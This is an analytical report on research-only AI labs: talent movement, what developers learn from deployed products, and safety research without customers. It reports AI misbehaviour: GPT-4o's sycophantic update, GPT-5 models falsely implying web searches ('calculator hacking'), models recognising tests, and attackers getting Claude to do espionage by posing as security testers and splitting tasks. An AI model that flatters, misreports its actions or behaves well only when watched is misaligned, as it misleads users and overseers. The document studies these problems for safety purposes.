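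In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers that covered ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers. A set list of failures suits agents because it specifies what to fix and lets them measure whether they have fixed it. Success on such a list wouldn't show whether agents can find unlisted failures, or whether their fixes would hold in a more capable model. Because Anthropic sells the models that power such agents, other groups need to repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

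Research-only labs may gain more from agents in work limited by staff rather than computing power. Until now, a small group that wanted to read 100,000 conversations for signs of deception, or write thousands of test questions, needed staff it couldn't afford. Agents can do much of this work cheaply, and the equivalent of 50 extra workers helps a group of ten more than it helps a company of several thousand.

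Human researchers with unusual ideas could also remain valuable for longer than the forecast suggests. When Patel asked Sutskever what a lab would gain from many copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, "because you want people who think differently rather than the same." He also said language models resemble one another because developers train them on the same data. If he's right, labs that rent the same agents will tend to get similar suggestions, and a lab with little compute could still find an idea the others missed. It would then need enough chips to show that the idea works in a large model, or a developer willing to test it.

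## Can it attract and keep good researchers?

A lab that hopes to beat richer competitors with better ideas needs the few people likely to have them. According to Sina Tech, Leonis Capital estimates that probably only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead the training of a near-frontier model. Labs without products have hired some of the best-known people in this group but have had more trouble keeping them. There is very little data on whether such labs attract safety researchers in particular.

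### What researchers want

Some researchers leave commercial developers because they don't want to work on products. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former DeepMind engineer as saying that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind has moved most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to other projects, including Gemini. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. The company also introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, which made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish.

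A research-only lab can offer researchers a free choice of topic, a small team and shares that might become very valuable. Likomanova, a recruiter for Radical Ventures, adds in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that founders can build their own philosophy into a new company, whether they care most about alignment or about faster progress. She also contrasts neolabs with established developers that face "growing safety and regulatory demands". For some researchers, part of the appeal may be that they would face fewer safety demands at a new lab.

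Commercial developers still offer more compute and better pay, as Likomanova acknowledges. They also offer influence. A researcher who makes ChatGPT more honest affects around a billion users, while the same work at SSI has so far affected none. SSI's staff also have no published papers from their time there, which could matter if they want to return to a university.

Product work may push researchers out of DeepMind, but most of those who leave don't go to labs without products. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures that the data company Zeki gave Nolan. The remaining 40 per cent covers all other destinations, including universities, Microsoft and any research-only labs. Staff told Nolan that they left for reasons including cash offers, low morale and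 the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

The companies they join are becoming more commercial too. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Job adverts are a poor guide to how many people a company employs, but some researchers who left DeepMind to avoid product work may be disappointed.

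### How well the large developers keep their staff

Two datasets compare the main developers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, measured how many employees stayed for two years. Zeki calculated how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
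| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio exaggerates how loyal staff are at a fast-growing company. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one doubles in size, it has to hire 1,100 people, or 11 for each departure. If the other grows by 10 per cent, it hires 200, or two for each departure. The growth can be removed with a simple formula:

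share of staff who left = growth rate ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Zeki puts average annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 per cent of the staff it had at the start of the year and OpenAI about 21 per cent. Anthropic therefore seems better at keeping people, though by a factor of three rather than the factor of four in the raw ratios.

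Neither dataset gives a figure for a research-only lab, but one of SignalFire's comes close. Its 80 per cent retention rate for Anthropic covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Nearly all of them joined before Anthropic had a product. Most then stayed while it became a commercial developer and their shares rose enormously in value. This is good evidence that a research-only builder can hire committed people, but much weaker evidence that it could have kept them without selling anything.

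### The bidding of 2025 and the uses of a high valuation

In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting for its new superintelligence group, and Mark Zuckerberg often made offers personally to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, though Meta disputed the description. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached.

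A small lab can't pay such sums in cash, so it offers shares, and a higher valuation lets it give away less of the company. To match a $100 million offer, a lab valued at $1 billion has to give the researcher a 10 per cent stake. At $12 billion, Thinking Machines' valuation in 2025, the stake falls to 0.8 per cent, and at $50 billion to 0.2 per cent. Leonis therefore calls valuations recruiting infrastructure. A famous recruit also tends to push the valuation up, so the lab can hire the next researcher for a smaller stake.

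Shares in a private lab, however, are worth much less to an employee than cash. Employees usually can't sell them freely, and if another company buys the lab cheaply, investors often get their money back first. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers also expect AI to take over much of their own work, so they want to earn as much as possible while their skills are still scarce. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, mentioned in Zvi's *AI #195*, gives its staff a way to sell their shares, which SSI can't offer. The listing may also let some of them leave, since a researcher who is already rich can afford to work for a nonprofit.

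A nonprofit safety research organisation has no shares to give, so it has to rely on its mission and the freedom it offers. Anthropic competes for the same people by promising to make AI safe, and it can also offer them shares, large models and a great deal of compute. Lazzaro (2024) wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders might be helping Anthropic to recruit.

### The departures from Thinking Machines Lab

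Mira Murati took about 20 colleagues with her when she left OpenAI in 2024. Thinking Machines, the company she started with some of them, has since lost four of its six co-founders. One of the four, Andrew Tulloch, turned Meta down at first but joined it in October 2025, in one of the best-paid jobs in the industry. Even so, he was leaving less than a year later, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

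In January 2026 Murati told staff at a meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, for poor performance and talking to competitors, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Luke Metz, another co-founder, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during the meeting. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired all three. Five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI.

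Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and that stress and workload had gone beyond what her health could take (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was coming back. Axios reports that she wanted a more focused job than co-founder. Founders of a small company may have to do research, recruit, manage people and meet investors, whereas a company with thousands of employees can let a senior researcher concentrate on research.

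Some turnover among founders is normal. If each of six co-founders independently had an 80 per cent chance of staying for two years, the rate SignalFire found for Anthropic's employees, the chance that all six would stay is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, but the chance of losing four or more is less than 2 per cent. Thinking Machines lost four in well under two years, so either it was an unusually difficult place to work or one departure made others more likely.

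The second explanation is plausible for any small lab. Researchers often follow people they trust. Two of John Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues at DeepMind went to Anthropic soon after he did. OpenAI would still have thousands of employees if 20 people followed a leader out, as they did with Murati. A lab of 50 that lost 20 people to a departing founder would be without two-fifths of its staff and perhaps the only people who understood some of its experiments.

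A founder's departure can also lower a lab's valuation, which makes the shares it offers to replacements worth less. The January departures unsettled some of Thinking Machines' investors and may have contributed to its failure to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, though investors could also have thought the price was too high. Daniel Gross's move from SSI to Meta seems to have done less harm, perhaps because investors had invested mainly because of Ilya Sutskever.

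### Discovery Loop's first months

Discovery Loop has had no trouble attracting people. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google to found it in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that thousands of people applied within 24 hours. The company held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office, and by December it had 43 staff. Even if everyone but the founders was hired through those interviews, the company hired fewer than one person for every ten interviews.

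Dean says he looks for people who collaborate, can work on many kinds of problem and believe in the mission. He also claims that his staff are at least ten times as productive per person as those he has seen elsewhere, but he makes the claim in a post that invites applications and doesn't say how he measured productivity. Three people on the team hold the ACM Prize in Computing, which is better evidence of the team's quality.

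Few labs could copy this. Dean spent 27 years at Google, and his co-founders are nearly as well known as he is. Investors were discussing a valuation of about $10 billion in August, and by 11 September the company was seeking $50 billion, according to Reuters' *AI startup Discovery Loop seeks around $50 billion valuation, Business Insider reports*. If investors had agreed, an employee who owned a thousandth of the company would have seen that stake rise on paper from $10 million to $50 million in a few weeks. Four months is also too short to judge whether Discovery Loop can keep its staff.

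Discovery Loop also isn't mainly a safety lab. It plans to automate machine learning research first, as its own first customer, before moving on to other sciences. Dean doesn't mention safety or alignment in his December post, though he did say in a talk that the founders "might make decisions that are not in the company's financial interest" for the good of society, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. The company's success in hiring is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab devoted to safety could do the same.

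### Where safety researchers work

In early 2026 the London data firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who work full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 per cent, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Anthropic had 119 of them. Its broad definition covered people who protect users' mental health as well as alignment researchers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but wouldn't provide their own. Anthropic argued that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, which would make any count of specialists misleading.

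Perhaps 600 people across the field worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, at around 70 organisations, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions. These numbers are partly guesses based on staff pages and published research, and they may undercount safety staff at the large developers. They are based on a narrower definition than Glass.ai's, so subtracting one count from the other wouldn't show how many safety researchers work outside the commercial developers.

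AI safety organisations struggle more to find experienced researchers who can supervise beginners than to find beginners. Training programmes in the field expected more than 2,000 fellows to finish in 2026, and some accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. A safety research organisation with ten staff may have only one or two people who can supervise, so losing one can also stop it from hiring juniors.

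The evidence on which way safety researchers have moved since 2024 is anecdotal. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely in the case of DeepMind, but it didn't separate safety staff from others. The best-known individual moves go in several directions:

- Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, went to Anthropic in May 2024, while Sutskever left to found SSI.
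- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He left for Thinking Machines about six months later.
- Weng led safety research at OpenAI before she helped found Thinking Machines. She has now returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.
- Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI and later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers.

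Sutskever, Schulman and Weng all joined new labs, but only Sutskever is known to have stayed at one whose stated purpose is safety. Reporters are more likely to notice when a famous researcher changes jobs than when a junior one moves to a nonprofit, so these cases can't establish a trend.

### What the new labs do to the field

New labs let some researchers work on ideas that commercial developers have neglected. They also take people from other work, so their effect on safety depends on what those people would otherwise have done. If a researcher who was improving Gemini's coding skills leaves to study alignment, safety research gains. If someone leaves Anthropic's alignment team for a lab that publishes nothing, other researchers may lose access to years of that person's findings.

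Figures on founders suggest that American neolabs recruit mainly from companies. Among the 284 neolab founders Leonis studied, many of those in the United States had worked at Google, OpenAI or Meta, while European founders came largely from DeepMind. In China, more came through universities. Founders may differ from the people they hire, though. A university can also lose a whole research group when one professor leaves.

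The safety field is small enough that even a few hires per lab matter. If each of the 29 neolabs that The Economist counted wanted a five-person safety team, they would need 145 people, more than the number of safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Some neolabs could train beginners, but experienced people would have to come from existing teams. If the neolabs hired no safety staff, those teams would stay intact, but more labs would be building advanced AI with nobody assigned to make it safe.

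Departures also affect the researchers who stay. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that these companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing staff. On this view, research-only labs can improve safety at commercial developers without hiring anyone, because employees with somewhere else to go can object more forcefully. But if the most safety-minded employees leave, the company has fewer people to raise objections, and they may be easier to ignore.

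## What do developers learn about safety from releasing products?

Commercial developers have records of what millions of people do with their models, and a researcher who moves to a lab without products loses access to those records. Developers often cite what they learn from them as a safety reason for releasing products. The records help with faults that are common and easy to notice, but much less with rare disasters or with models that behave well only when their input suggests they are being monitored.

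### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

About two years after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore releases new systems gradually, to a growing group of people, and improves them as it learns. It offers its most capable models through its own services, which lets it watch for misuse and act on it.

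In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. A developer that expects such a jump should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

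This conclusion depends on each model being much like the last, so that lessons from one mostly apply to the next. Those lessons may not apply to a model that can do something quite new, such as reliably deceive its testers. OpenAI partly accepts this point, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release only tools that the AI has developed.

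Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the statement's clarity but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions. Brundage's point matters because a developer knows least about a model before anyone has used it, so a developer that needs firm proof of danger to hold a model back will nearly always release it.

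### From a fault to an updated model

A fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking shows how the feedback loop works. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A developer can deal with a fault like this in five steps:

1. People use the model, and the developer keeps records of conversations where its privacy rules allow.
2. Staff, or another model, search the records and users' complaints for behaviour that looks wrong.
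3. Researchers define the fault precisely enough for a grading model to recognise it, then count how often it occurs.
4. They add training examples that discourage it, change the model's standing instructions or block certain outputs.
5. They run the new test on the next model before release and count again afterwards.

Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that a developer can fix it. OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but the model still did it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

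### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

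A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the totals are:

honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w*

flattering answer = 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

The honest answer scores higher when *w*, the weight on approval, is zero, but once approval makes up more than 37.5 per cent of the total score, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards flattery.

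OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | The release process didn't include one |

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

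The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that the model flattered them, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to Bloomberg reporting in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

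OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly. It also planned to let some users try early versions and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

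This episode is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Within days, real use revealed a fault that OpenAI's standard tests had missed. But users' approval had helped cause the fault, and when OpenAI tried the model on a small group of real users, their approval hid it. People who rate one answer at a time may enjoy praise that harms them over several weeks. Complaints were more useful than ratings because they described what was wrong.

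OpenAI could probably have found the fault without releasing the update. Sycophancy was a well-known problem, and Ren and colleagues' 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks included a test for it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company hadn't made this work part of its release checks. A research-only lab would not have had the thumbs-up data, though it could have made a similar mistake with paid graders who liked flattery.

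OpenAI could hardly have learned in a lab how people's use of ChatGPT had changed. It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year before. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. A developer can therefore learn from usage records which faults matter most, even when researchers already know the faults exist.

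### Finding patterns in millions of conversations

A developer with millions of users can't have staff read every conversation, and many users would object if it did. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, an Anthropic system in which Claude does most of the reading. Claude summarises each conversation, for example by naming the task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and a standard algorithm uses these to group the summaries. Claude then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can explore from broad topics to narrow ones.

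The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 per cent in the right category, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with too few users and has Claude check the descriptions. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions, but this may not be conclusive, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output.

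Clio can find misuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but Anthropic found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and banned them. A lab that tests its model one conversation at a time could not find this, because the pattern is visible only across many accounts.

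Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The researchers had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had often flagged CVs and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and few testers would have thought to check for the latter. They had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some of these errors may be Claude's, because the researchers treated its ratings as correct.

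For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections so that authorised staff can trace results to particular accounts. This makes Clio more useful against abuse, but users have to trust Anthropic with more of their data.

Clio is least useful for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that one person asking for help with a terrible crime would not form a group, and they warn that Clio can't prove a type of misuse is absent. Clio analyzes only conversations, so it can't show what people do with the answers.

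### What misuse reports reveal

Anthropic has a separate team that investigates serious misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the team detects suspicious activity, tries to work out who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses its findings to improve the company's defences. In an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic reported that it had updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware.

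In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

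The hackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September because the activity went on for so long. The company spent ten days working out the operation's full extent, banned accounts as it found them and told the organisations affected. It then improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

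Testers could have measured Claude's hacking skills before release, and they might have tried either trick. They would have found it harder to predict how a well-funded group would combine them with ordinary hacking tools to attack many targets at once. The operation also showed that Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, which made it less dangerous because the hackers had to check its results.

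Anthropic learned this from an attack that harmed people, though. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude but could not return the stolen data. The method also spread to other attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted it, from state services to lone individuals. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it loses track of attackers who switch to another company's model.

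These reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because Anthropic publishes the most notable cases. They still help a research-only lab, which can read about the hackers' tricks and train its own models to resist them. But Anthropic does not publish the full conversations, which would be the best material for building tests.

### Using old conversations to test new models

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that this has influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which signs that the model recognised tests rose from 2 per cent in an early version to 20.6 per cent in a later one. If this continues, good test results could become a less reliable guide to how a model will behave after release. Realistic conversations help because they give the model fewer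 clues that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested new models on conversations that people had already had with older ones. They took a conversation up to one of the user's messages, deleted everything after it and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for known faults. The forecast is a simple proportion:

predicted rate of a fault = replies with the fault ÷ all replies the new model wrote

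If the new model lies about its use of tools in 20 of 100,000 replies, for example, the researchers expect about the same rate after release. They then check that prediction by grading real conversations with the same method.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4 the researchers forecast the rates of 20 faults, from sexual content to false claims about using tools, before they looked at the real rates. Their results were mixed:

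- For faults whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.
- Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases.
- The method did not beat the simple guess that each fault would remain as common as in the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults but not on average.
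- The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

The simple guess did well partly because many faults were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Old conversations are more useful when a model's behaviour changes a lot, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real ChatGPT, not to changes in what people asked. Engineers can probably fix some of those differences.

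The method's simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests or ordinary use, it classified about 5 per cent of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, but 99 to 100 per cent of the conventional tests. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one, but conventional tests are easy enough to recognise that it could.

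The researchers also found that searching simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. This is only one fairly common fault that they already knew about, but the finding suggests that records from one release can help a developer find faults in the next model before users encounter them. A lab that has never released anything has no such records for its first model.

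### Which failures can developers learn from?

How much a developer can learn from a failure after release depends on how often it happens, whether anyone notices and whether the developer can undo the harm. The examples below are rough judgements.

| Failure | How common | Who would notice | Can the developer undo it? | Value of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering users | Common | Many users | Mostly | High |
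| Blocking harmless requests | Common | The users affected | Yes | High |
| Coordinated spam | Fairly common | The developer, by comparing accounts | Mostly | High |
| A hacking campaign run by AI | Uncommon | The developer or the victims, after a delay | Partly | Medium |
| Behaving well only when watched | Unknown | Perhaps nobody | Depends on what the model does | Low |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Very rare | Perhaps nobody until an attack | No | Very low |

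Release is a powerful way to find failures that are rare but visible. If a failure happens in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* conversations is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test with a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing even one case. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week with the released model, the failure will happen about 50 times a week. The developer still has to find those 50 cases, and if each could kill thousands of people, it must not wait for them to happen.

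Releases are also hard to undo fully. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not reverse a decision that someone had already made on the model's advice. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it at all and receives no records of how people use it.

A common objection to iterative deployment is that nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe. If a model helps start a pandemic or permanently escapes human control, there may be no next version to improve. Defenders reply that smaller failures will come first and give warning. OpenAI's belief in gradual progress matters most here, since a sudden jump in ability could lead to a catastrophe without smaller failures first.

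The history of AI-assisted hacking gives the reply some support. In June 2025 Anthropic identified an operation in which people used Claude to help with break-ins but directed the work themselves. About three months later it found the espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the work. The earlier case showed where such abilities were heading, and Anthropic had expected them to grow, but it was struck by how quickly they did. Despite this warning, it failed to prevent the more serious operation. Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes biological misuse among its seven kinds of harm, so at least some attempts leave traces that a developer can find.

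Deception is a harder case. A model that is bad at hiding its aims will make mistakes that people notice. A model that hides them better will make fewer, so the developer may see less evidence as the danger grows. Training the model to stop each visible mistake could also leave only the faults that nobody can see.

Warnings only help a developer that acts on them. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before release, but the company released it anyway. Even a developer with plenty of feedback can easily ignore a warning that is only a vague impression when the other results look good.

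### What can a lab without customers use instead?

A research-only lab can replace part of this feedback with hired testers, trusted users, its own staff and public collections of conversations, but each misses something different.

A well-funded lab can afford to hire testers. If 1,000 people each had 20 five-minute conversations a day for 30 days, they would produce 600,000 conversations in 50,000 hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $30 an hour. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about six times. But testers know they are working. Few will ask about a real divorce or a real plan to commit fraud, and nobody will spend months becoming attached to the model. The model may also detect that the requests are artificial.

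Trusted users have real work to do, so their requests are more natural. They can also report problems in detail and keep the model confidential. A lab that chooses them carefully will exclude most criminals, which makes the trial safer, but the lab will learn little about misuse. A small group may also miss a problem that a larger one would notice, as happened in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o. If OpenAI limits its most dangerous future models to trusted users, it will face the same drawbacks, and a research-only lab will be at less of a disadvantage for those models.

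Staff can give a model long and difficult tasks before anyone outside the lab sees it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some employees who were given access to a model built for long tasks found failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests. OpenAI presents this as evidence for iterative deployment, but a lab without customers could have learned the same thing.

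Williams and colleagues also tried their forecasting method on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, its coding tool. They could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, so they had another model imitate the responses of files and other software. When the imitating model had enough information about the original work, a model asked to tell the imitation from the real records did little better than chance. A lab the size of SSI could do something similar, but if 50 employees each gave a model 20 tasks a day, they would need about six months to produce 120,000 records. The lab would also learn very little from those records about how a lonely teenager or a fraudster uses a chatbot, because they would mostly show AI researchers writing code.

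WildChat, the best-known public collection of chatbot conversations, contains a million conversations that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. For ordinary chatbot faults, then, a research-only lab can get much of the benefit of usage records from free public data.

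Forecasts from WildChat are much less accurate for agents. For the six faults most closely tied to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and they took place before agents were widely used. Outsiders know how accurate the forecasts are only because OpenAI checked them against private records. A lab with an unusual model and no users could make a forecast from WildChat but couldn't check it.

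Invented conversations may also be more informative than they seem. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank models from several developers by how often they misbehaved. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. They suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, in which case neither provides much evidence about rare and serious deception.

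A research-only lab could also collect a dataset like WildChat by offering its model free to volunteers who agree to share their conversations. This would count as deployment, but the lab wouldn't need customers, revenue or a product launch. It would have to pay for inference and give up some secrecy. It would learn how ordinary people use its model and which faults bother them, though people planning crimes are unlikely to volunteer.

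## How much safety research can be done without customers?

A lab without customers can do a great deal of safety research, but it usually needs someone else's model. Researchers with no commercial product worked out how to train AI on human judgements. Others discovered that a small amount of bad training can make a helpful model malicious, but they used a model that OpenAI had built for paying customers.

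### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of these results, which came from OpenAI and DeepMind when neither sold a language model. The researchers wanted to teach AI systems tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Normally a programmer would write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and the system would learn by trial and error to get a high score. If the formula is slightly wrong, the system may learn to score well without doing what the programmer wanted.

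The researchers replaced the formula with human choices. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system plays a video game or controls a simulated robot, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score behaviour as people would.

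The reward predictor turns its scores for two clips, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a probability:

chance that people prefer clip 1 = e^*r*₁ ÷ (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predictor assigns a 73 per cent probability to people choosing the first. If people keep choosing the second, training raises the second clip's score and lowers the first's.

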